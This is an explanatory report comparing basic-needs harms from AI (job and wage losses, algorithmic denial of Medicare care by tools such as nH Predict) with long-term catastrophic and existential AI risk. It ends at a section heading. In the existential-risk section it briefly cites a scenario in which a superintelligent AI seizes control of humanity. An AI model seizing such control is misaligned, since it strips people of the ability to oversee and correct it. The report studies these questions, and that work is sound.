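# Should Basic-Needs Failures from AI Take Priority over Long-Term Catastrophic Risk?

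## What is being compared, and what priority means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that used to need human thought, such as reading a scan, answering a customer or writing a program. Some people worry about workers who lose their income to automation, or families who lose treatment or food aid because of an automated decision. Others worry about catastrophes ranging from the scale of a world war to the end of humanity. Money, research time and political effort are scarce, so whatever goes to one concern is usually unavailable for the other.

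A basic-needs failure occurs when a person falls below, or is kept below, the level of income, healthcare or food that a decent life requires. That level has no single agreed measure. International agencies set separate thresholds for income, food and health, and some are much stricter than others.

### The lines, and how many people fall below them

The usual benchmark for income is the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3.00 per person per day in 2021 purchasing power parity, which converts currencies so that a dollar buys roughly the same goods everywhere. In its September poverty update, the World Bank (2026) estimated that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, lived below the line in 2024. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects 811 million for 2026, with the poverty rate unchanged since 2019. Between March and September 2026, new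 surveys and other corrections lowered the 2024 estimate by 22.5 million, so small changes in the total are weak evidence of real changes in poverty.

*Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) links life below the very low poverty line of $3.00 a day to going without basics such as food and shelter, and calls this definition austere. Richer countries use higher lines because the things they regard as basic cost more there. An office worker in a rich country who loses a job to AI, and then a home, has suffered a basic-needs failure by local standards, even if their income never comes near $3.00 a day. With a line of $8.30 a day, the World Bank's count of people in poverty rises to 3.7 billion, nearly half of humanity.

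The UN's main measure for food is the prevalence of undernourishment, which the Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO) *Prevalence of undernourishment* defines as the estimated share of people whose habitual diet gives too little energy for a normal, active and healthy life. By that measure, 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world, went hungry in 2025, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). That is a central estimate, and FAO gave a range of 608 to 696 million at the United Nations briefing. Far more people fall short on looser measures. About 2.1 billion sometimes had to compromise on the quality or quantity of what they ate, and 2.69 billion could not afford a healthy diet. In 2021, the year whose prices the poverty line uses, a healthy diet cost an average of $3.44 a day, more than the daily budget of a person at the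 line.

Health is the hardest of the three to count. The World Health Organization, or WHO (2025), in a monitoring report produced with the World Bank, estimates that 4.6 billion people, 57% of the world, lacked access to essential health services in 2023. WHO starts from an index that scores each country's services from 0 to 100, then uses 12 indicators to estimate what share of people receive the whole set of services at once. The 4.6 billion therefore includes people who get some of the services but not all of them, so WHO's fact sheet *Universal health coverage (UHC)* (2025) is more accurate in describing them as "not fully covered". A separate measure counts people in financial hardship. A household qualifies if its out-of-pocket health spending exceeds 40% of what remains after basic needs, or if it is already in poverty and has any such spending. By this measure, 2.1 billion people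 were in financial hardship in 2022, but the figure excludes those who did not seek care because they could not pay.

These totals cannot be added together because the same person may be poor, hungry and without a doctor. WHO states that even the overlap between its own two health measures is impossible to estimate. Before considering AI's role, the number of people in need ranges from 645 million to 4.6 billion, a factor of seven, depending on where the line is drawn.

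### How much of this has to do with AI

None of these counts measures harm from AI. The UN agencies behind the hunger figures cite conflict, extreme weather and aid cuts as the threats to progress. Mahler finds that 33 of the 43 countries not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. The count of hungry people would include a family that fled a war and that no available AI tool could have fed, although its hunger is not a harm from AI.

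AI causes a deprivation when the person would have stayed above the line if nobody had deployed the system. A clear example is a call-centre worker who cannot pay for medicine after their employer automates the job. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones. The share of jobs at risk is therefore highest where extreme poverty is rarest, but poorer countries have many more workers, so a small share can still be a large number of people. A job at risk also does not necessarily leave someone in need, since that depends on the worker's next job, their savings and what the state provides.

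In a less obvious category, AI fails to relieve a deprivation it did not create. The person would be below the line even if AI did not exist, but some workable use of it would have lifted them above. The World Bank argues that small, cheap AI tools could bring better medical care and farming advice to millions of people in poor countries. It also notes that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet. There is no good estimate of how many of the 811 million fall into this category, and the number depends on which uses count as workable.

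Such a failure may not count as a harm from AI. A company that sells a diagnostic tool only to rich hospitals has made no poor patient worse off. This matters because the case for putting basic needs first often relies on the large number of people whose needs are already unmet. If AI caused only a small part of that deprivation, the numbers support fighting poverty in general, perhaps with AI as one tool, and AI projects have to compete with vaccines and cash transfers as well as with preventing catastrophe.

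### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins a large part of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some writers define catastrophic risk more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harms that reach about 10% of the world's population and still allow recovery, and calls a harm existential when recovery is impossible. Its historical examples of catastrophic harm include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza.

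Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, lists others: a global totalitarian regime that never ends, or a superintelligent AI that takes control and keeps some humans alive much as humans conserve giant pandas.

The boundary between catastrophe and basic-needs failure is less sharp than the labels suggest. Grey and Segerie include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies among their catastrophic risks, so deprivation on a large enough scale counts as a catastrophe. They also reproduce a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that sorts risks by scope, from one person to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. One person's death from hunger and human extinction are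 both crushing and differ on the grid only in scope. Much of the moral disagreement is about how much scope should matter when severity is equal.

People often describe the contrast as near-term versus long-term harm, but "long-term" can refer to when the catastrophe happens or to how long its effects last. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI ethics also use the two terms to distinguish how advanced the AI is and how certain or extreme the harm is. In their example of the resulting confusion, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it would come soon.

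How soon a harm happens doesn't determine how long its effects last. An AI catastrophe could happen within a few years and have effects that never end. A deprivation happening today can also have lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that present-day algorithms perpetuate might have irreversible consequences for inequality. A reader who cares only about people now alive may still fear extinction. Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, recommends telling the general public that they and everyone they know might die, without bringing in philosophy about the far future.

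### What it means to put one first, and for whom

"Priority" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes using different ones.

One cause has marginal priority over another when the next dollar or hour spent on it would do more good. This depends on what others are already doing. Suppose anti-poverty work receives $900 million and catastrophe prevention receives $10 million, with the best prevention projects still unfunded. The next dollar may then do more good in prevention, until that budget reaches, say, $50 million and the good projects run out. Prevention would have marginal priority today, even though anti-poverty work should still get the larger share of total funding. Evidence that a cause has marginal priority is therefore weak evidence that it should get the larger share, and the reverse is also true.

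Lexical priority is far stronger. One goal has lexical priority over another when any gain in the first, however small, outweighs every gain in the second, just as any word beginning with "a" comes before every word beginning with "b" in a dictionary. Bostrom says that for certain utilitarians reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but he bases this on a calculation in which the stakes are so large that they outweigh everything else. Different inputs could in principle reverse that result, which could not happen under a lexical ranking. Some theories that start from people who lack enough come close to a lexical ranking in the opposite direction, with those people's needs first.

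The answer also depends on who is choosing. A private donor can move money between causes almost freely, so the marginal question is the natural one. A government has duties to its own citizens and controls laws as well as a budget, so it can often act on both harms and must decide how much to devote to each. An AI company's own products may cause the harm. It can decide not to release a system, and it may owe more to the people its products injure than a bystander owes to people in general need. Researchers' skills do not transfer easily, so a specialist in disability benefits cannot spend next year studying the inner workings of neural networks.

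How researchers define AI safety also affects what they prioritise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, show that many researchers and organisations define it, explicitly or in practice, as the prevention of catastrophe from future systems. This definition makes work on economic harm marginal before anyone has compared its merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety. Their proposal does not rank these projects, but it keeps the definition of the field from settling the ranking.

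### Longtermism and expected value

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly. Strong longtermism holds that they matter most in the most important decisions. The usual argument is that the future could contain vastly more people than the present. Strong longtermism does not by itself put existential risk first. *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts strong longtermism for the sake of argument but argues that existential risk should not be the sole priority, because the values, institutions and distributions of power that take hold this century might also last for a very long time.

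Expected value is the tool with which longtermists, and many others, compare uncertain options. To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the expected gain from an action $x$, relative to a baseline $b$ in which one wastes the resources, into two parts:

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

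Here $P$ is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs and $K$ is the expected value of the world if none does. The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving world better. One of the essay's examples is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0% but lower the value of all future civilisation by 5%. If $K_b$ is 100, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, so the world government would lower expected value overall despite removing the risk. Relieving poverty counts in the second part, and counts for more the longer its benefits last. The formula leaves out any good that people enjoy before a catastrophe, which is a reasonable simplification if the future is enormous but a poor one for anyone who cares mainly about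 people alive now.

### The quantities a comparison needs

Under any moral theory, comparing the two harms requires knowing how badly each person is hurt, how many people are hurt, how likely the harm is, and how much a unit of effort would change any of these. Theories differ on how to combine these quantities, and under some, they should not be multiplied together at all.

Suppose two projects each cost $1 million. One has an 80% chance of lifting 1,000 people above the poverty line, or 800 people in expectation. The other funds research to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. It lowers the probability of that catastrophe by one in ten million, which averts 800 deaths in expectation. The research looks better because death is worse than poverty. However, trials and surveys can check the 80% estimate, and there is no comparable way to check the estimate for the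 research. If the research actually lowers the probability by one in a billion, it averts eight deaths in expectation.

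## Livelihoods: how AI removes income and how much it has removed so far

Most people of working age pay for food, housing and medicine with wages, either their own or a relative's. AI can cause a basic-needs failure by taking those wages away. But a lot has to happen after software becomes able to do a task before a family cannot pay its rent, and most available statistics cover only the early steps.

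### From a task to an income

Economists define a job's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed job won't necessarily disappear. In the Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, MIT researcher Neil Thompson explains that to replace a worker, an employer has to be able to give the system all the information it needs, and the system has to cost less than the worker. For example, software can check a patient in at a doctor's office, but it needs access to private records to give medical advice.

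The effect on pay depends on which tasks the software takes over, and a worker can lose income to automation without losing the job. Satellite navigation replaced the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, which was knowing the streets. Many more people could then drive for a living, so wages fell while the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers replaced the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders on higher pay.

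An employer who needs fewer people can lay some off or stop hiring. Layoffs hurt people who may already have rent to pay and children to support, while a hiring freeze mostly hurts people looking for their first job, who don't appear in layoff counts.

A person who loses a wage may still stay above the threshold with help from savings, relatives or the state. But unemployment insurance offers limited protection, even in a rich country. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an official finding that most unemployed Americans in 2022 did not apply for it. Some governments also automate decisions on welfare payments, and these systems can wrongly cut off people who qualify.

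### How many displaced workers end up in need

Displaced workers are people who lose a job involuntarily, for instance because the employer closes or abolishes the position. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counted 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 through 2025, whatever the cause. Among the long-tenured (at least three years in the job) aged 25 to 54, 72.9% were working again by January 2026. Of the long-tenured workers who went from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before.

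Take 1,000 workers in that age group who lose long-held jobs. At these rates, 729 of them find work and 271 do not. If all 729 work full-time, about 372 of them earn less than before. The next steps need assumptions, because the figures do not cover household budgets. Suppose savings or a partner's wage carry half of the 271, and state benefits carry 60% of the remainder. Suppose also that one in 20 of the people on lower pay falls below the threshold for a decent life. The number in need is then

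$$271 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 + 372 \times 0.05 \approx 73$$

Here the number of displaced workers is almost fourteen times the number in need, but that ratio depends on how many find work again and on state benefits. Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that people who lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 were about 10 percentage points more likely than other displaced workers to be unemployed a year later. If that raises the number without work from 271 to 371, the number in need rises to about 90. If the state pays no benefits, it rises to about 200. Age also makes a large difference, since only 57.3% of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 had found work again.

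The count of displaced workers is also too low in some ways, because it leaves out children who depend on a lost wage and graduates who were never hired.

Exposure to AI is an even weaker indicator of need than displacement is. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, combined exposure with a measure of how well workers could handle losing a job, including factors such as savings. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed jobs, 26.5 million were in occupations with a high capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million were in exposed jobs with a low capacity to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative ones. A different version of the same research, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement*, puts that last group at 3.3 million. Because the two estimates differ so much, they are a rough guide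 to where help might be needed but can't be used to predict how many people will need it.

### The forecast of one worker in eleven

In October 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could lower employment by another 3%. For both estimates, he assumed that AI will eventually raise productivity in developed economies by 15% (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

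Each 1% gain in productivity from new technology has historically pushed 0.5 to 0.6% of workers out of their jobs and reduced hiring by about 0.2%, according to *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, Zhao Ying's (赵颖) Chinese-language account of Briggs's note. An assumed 15% productivity gain from AI would therefore displace 7.5 to 9% of workers and reduce hiring by about 3%. The estimate depends on that 15% and on AI displacing people at the same rate as earlier technologies. In 2025 Briggs and a colleague used the same 15% and estimated that 6 to 7% of workers would be displaced, within a range of 3 to 14%.

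In the United States, 9% is about 15 million people. Briggs said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that he expects this displacement to take ten years and to raise unemployment by less than one percentage point in any year. The US economy already loses about 29 million jobs a year and creates about 30 million, so displacing another 1.5 million workers a year would be a modest addition. On the same podcast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu said he expects net job losses of less than 2 to 4% over the next five years, and larger losses later if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers rather than helps them.

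Briggs's own evidence suggests that job losses are unlikely to be spread evenly over ten years. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk or machine operator, held steady while the economy grew but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Briggs also looked at 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard, such as photo processors and travel agents. Their employment fell by a quarter in five years on average, and by an extra 4% for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. A recession is also the worst time to lose a job, because vacancies are scarce and a partner may lose theirs too.

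If 15 million American workers were displaced over the decade, about 1.35 million would end up in need at the worked example's rate of 90 per 1,000 displaced. At the rate without benefits, the number would be about 3 million. Both figures depend on assumed shares, but they suggest that how governments respond to displacement could matter as much as its scale.

### What has happened so far

The wave of layoffs that many people expected in 2026 did not come. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Employers laid off 1% of their workers in September. Goldman Sachs expects one more year like this before AI displacement has a larger effect.

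Employers cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, more than for any other reason. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a separate Goldman count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, only about 1,200 of them in October 2026. Such attributions are weak evidence, because a company that is cutting jobs after hiring too many people may prefer to blame AI. If AI did cause all 208,000 layoffs, and 90 of every 1,000 laid-off workers fell into need, about 19,000 workers would have done so.

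The shortfall in white-collar jobs seems to come more from reduced hiring than from layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million that the 2005–2019 trend would give. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," its researchers wrote. The whole gap would disappear if, for reasons other than AI, white-collar job growth after 2019 had been due to run about 0.7 percentage points a year below that trend. The researchers mention high interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes. However, white-collar employment has also fallen in absolute terms, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

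The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP payroll data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with workers of the same age in less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the highly exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other, leaving the highly exposed group about 19% behind. Experienced workers show no such gap. Most of the change came from reduced hiring, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

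That last detail is the best reason to suspect AI, since high interest rates would not obviously single out those occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and note that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) did not find an effect on unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group always rises in summer, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in earlier years. The rate did not spike in 2026, and it did not rise significantly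 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this wider rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reached a similar result for the whole workforce. Its October analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

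In *AI and the US labour market* (2026), European Central Bank economists Moder and Pommer did find that employment growth was lower in US occupations where AI is more likely to replace workers. They rate this risk as high where an occupation is highly exposed to AI and AI does little to complement the worker. A programmer and a computer science teacher are equally exposed, for example, but the teacher's risk is lower. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% in high-risk occupations and grew by 13% in low-risk ones. After adjusting for differences between industries, they estimate the gap in growth at about 15 percentage points.

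The 15-point gap need not contradict the studies that find no effect, because much of it reflects growth in safe jobs rather than losses in risky ones. The comparison also starts in 2019, so it includes the pandemic and more than two years before ChatGPT. Moder and Pommer note that their method does not control for whether anyone in an occupation adopted AI. Remote work is another possible explanation, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work.

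### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a café instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation but does not raise the unemployment rate. The 19% gap and the flat unemployment rate among graduates can therefore both be correct. For meeting basic needs, a disappointing job is much better than no job.

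The studies also use different data. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* explains that the household survey has a much smaller sample than the ADP records, which makes it hard to study narrow age groups at different levels of exposure, so the survey can miss a real effect on a small group. ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, so an effect in its payroll data may not be typical of the country. Brookings also describes a study in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

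Analyses of national employment that find no effect from AI could also easily have missed a small one. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimated in April that AI had cut job growth by roughly 16,000 a month over the past year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, which is small enough to miss. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that AI has made it harder for some young people to enter office work, has displaced a modest number of experienced workers, and has so far pushed few Americans into serious need.

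Wages are a possible exception. Moder and Pommer found no significant effect on them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw the adjustment mainly in employment rather than base pay. However, Edlich and Slok (2026) found the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use the AI model Claude to measure exposure. Real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The fall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant effect.

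Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A loss of that size could make rent or medicine unaffordable for someone just above the threshold, and it would not show up in counts of layoffs. But low-paid Americans had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so slower growth since 2023 may partly be a return to normal. Two studies also find little effect on pay, so it is too early to conclude that AI is cutting the wages of the poor.

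### Poorer countries

All of this evidence comes from the United States, where few people live near the $3.00 line. Estimates of exposure to AI are lower for poorer countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed, compared with 26% in low-income countries. In 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, estimated the shares exposed to generative AI alone at 34% and 11%. The World Bank's shares of jobs at risk of automation are lower still because they leave out jobs that AI would change without replacing the worker. A language model can do few of a farm labourer's tasks, and an employer without reliable electricity cannot automate much.

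Outsourced service work does not have that protection. The software that replaces a call-centre worker in Manila serving an American company's customers will run on servers elsewhere, whatever the state of the local grid. Acemoglu considers customer service and back-office work the most vulnerable at present, with eight or nine million such workers in the United States alone. Companies often send this work abroad, and someone who loses an outsourced job does not appear in American layoff figures. She may also have supported parents and siblings on a salary that was high by local standards, so one lost job could put several people in need.

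Governments in the poorest countries are less likely to replace lost income. In October 2026 the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs warned that AI and other rapid changes could deepen inequality, with women, young people, migrants, people with disabilities and low-income communities among those most at risk. *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the department wants governments to pay for continuous retraining rather than rely on new jobs alone. But nearly half of the world's poorest countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it, and their interest payments are the highest in a generation relative to revenue. Their governments will struggle to fund retraining or unemployment benefits.

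A UN panel warned in July that the rapid spread of AI could worsen global inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). But inequality can rise without anyone falling into deprivation, as it would if AI made rich countries much richer and left poor ones as they are. The warning is therefore a reason to expect that AI's benefits will miss the people who need them most, but it is weaker evidence that AI will make those people poorer.

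### Could wages fall below what people need to live?

Goldman's forecast assumes that AI will resemble earlier technologies, which left plenty of work for people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens if it instead approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people do at work. In the model, tasks differ in complexity and AI masters more complex ones over time. Wages depend on whether automation takes tasks from people faster than the accumulation of capital, such as computers and factories, makes their remaining work more valuable.

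A stripped-down version shows how the race works. Let $a$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the number of machines and $L$ the number of workers. In a task that machines can do, one machine does as much as one worker. The tasks depend on each other, so a shortage of one kind holds back the rest. As long as there are enough machines to leave people only the tasks that machines cannot do, one simple formula for output $Y$, and the wage $w$ that follows from it, is

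$$Y = \left[\frac{a^2}{K} + \frac{(1-a)^2}{L}\right]^{-1} \qquad w = \left(\frac{(1-a)\,Y}{L}\right)^2$$

The wage is what one more worker would add to output. Once machines can do everything, people and machines are interchangeable, so output is $K + L$ and one more worker adds exactly 1. The numbers below assume one worker.

| Tasks automated | Machines | Output | Wage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
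| 80% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 16 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 16 | 17 | 1 |

When the share of tasks automated rises from 50% to 80% and the number of machines stays the same, output rises but the wage falls by more than half. When the number of machines then grows to 16, the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck and the wage rises well above its starting level. When the last tasks are automated, the wage drops back to 1 and would stay there even with a million machines.

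The full model behaves similarly. If there is a limit to how complex tasks can be, AI automates every task in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, wages can rise indefinitely as long as enough very complex tasks remain for people, but they eventually collapse if too few remain. Korinek's overview *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that wages can decline even without full automation if automation proceeds too quickly. In one scenario, wages recover after collapsing, once enough capital has accumulated to make human labour scarce again.

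Good wages today are weak evidence against these models. In the main AGI scenario, wages grow before they collapse. In the aggressive scenario, where full automation takes five years, the collapse begins in year 3, so an economist looking at the data in year 2 would see little cause for concern.

Wages can collapse without falling below subsistence. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, labour and computing power earn equal returns after such a collapse, so a worker can charge no more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. A worker can live on that wage if the machine costs $100 a day, but at $2 a day the wage is below the World Bank's line for extreme poverty at today's prices. Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, so $2 might buy more than it does now. Food and housing may be exceptions because they need land, which machines cannot produce.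 Korinek and Suh find that when an input such as minerals is in fixed supply, growth can stall and the outlook for wages gets worse. Wages below subsistence therefore require nearly full automation, very cheap machines, and necessities that do not fall in price as fast as wages do.

Even then, a worker whose wage is below subsistence may have other income. In the last row of the table, the worker earns 1 out of a total output of 17, and the other 16 go to whoever owns the machines. If everyone owns a share of the machines, or the state taxes the owners and pays everyone an income, everyone can have enough to live on. Mass deprivation would follow only if most people owned little and the state did not redistribute. That is more likely if people who have lost their economic value also lose political power.

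Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation may deliver significant gains to workers in an AGI scenario, but would forgo a growing fraction of output. If a government could tax that output and share it out, it might do more for workers by letting automation proceed at full speed. Workers who expect no such help have good reason to prefer the delay.

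## Healthcare: how AI blocks access and how it extends it

Keeping a wage does not guarantee treatment. Insurers use software to predict how much care a patient needs, and they may refuse to pay for treatment. Hospitals use software to pick patients for extra help, and they may pick someone else. The only clinic nearby may miss an illness that AI could catch, and many of the clinics that need such AI most don't have it.

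### Predicting when care should end

The best-documented dispute over refused care concerns nH Predict, an algorithm from naviHealth, which is owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. It affects people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a set amount per member, so an insurer keeps more money when its members use less care. Weeks in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital, are expensive. The insurer can refuse to pay for the stay at the start or stop paying partway through.

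nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care that person should need, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, traces one such forecast to a patient. The person entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019, and a naviHealth document projected a need for 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". The patient's attorney said that naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. If a forecast like this sits near the middle of what similar patients needed, about half of them needed longer, and an insurer that stops paying on that day cuts them off too early.

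Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's summary of the Lokken lawsuit, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the care he received after the denial, but denies most other allegations and any liability.

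A judge dismissed several claims and let two proceed, both about the insurance contract. The plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the families argue that UnitedHealth broke this promise by using nH Predict. The company replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the algorithm works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, but not the source code (*Order*, 2026).

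No court has yet found that nH Predict caused anyone to lose care, and the case is still far from a verdict. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and set an approximate trial-ready date of December 2027. In September, the court postponed one of the earlier deadlines and asked both sides to propose changes to the others.

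News stories often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter traces the figure to the complaint, where it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among everyone else could be much lower.

### How many refusals there are, and how many involve AI

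Better figures exist on admissions to skilled nursing facilities. The US health department's inspector general examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers, which cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that insurers refused 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of the refusals they reconsidered.

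Out of 1,000 requests, that means 120 refusals, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. If the 98 unchallenged refusals were all correct, insurers wrongly refused about 21 requests in every 1,000, or 114 if those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Even the lower figure could be slightly too high, because an insurer may reverse a decision after a doctor supplies a missing document.

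NaviHealth handled half of these requests and refused 14% of the ones it handled. Insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, its first full year with naviHealth in charge of these requests. The rate had reached 12.9% by June 2024, according to a letter to the company from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

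The algorithm may not have caused that rise. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, and the refusal rates for other kinds of recovery care also suggest another cause. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that insurers refused 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals. The Minnesota court accepted UnitedHealth's evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. Insurers therefore refuse the most expensive care most often, though this algorithm plays no part in those decisions, which suggests that their financial incentive matters more than the software.

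Software may still make refusals quicker and more frequent. When UnitedHealthcare tested a different model in 2021, the minutes of an internal committee recorded faster reviews and a higher refusal rate. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence against the treatment that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but the minutes include no independent check.

Across all types of care, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). AI led to at most that many refusals by these insurers that year, and probably far fewer. Insurers were refusing care long before they had AI tools, some refusals are medically justified, and insurers do not report to the government whether software influenced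 a decision. AI review is also spreading to traditional Medicare, where the government began testing it on selected services in six states in January 2026.

A patient who is refused coverage can still get care if the family can pay, as Lokken's could, at least for a time. A family without savings may have to take a parent home before she can walk safely. The senators' letter cites a 2026 systematic review by Murphy and colleagues that associates the delays from such refusals with measurable harm to patients, but nobody knows how many refusals lead to such harm.

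### Ranking patients by what they cost

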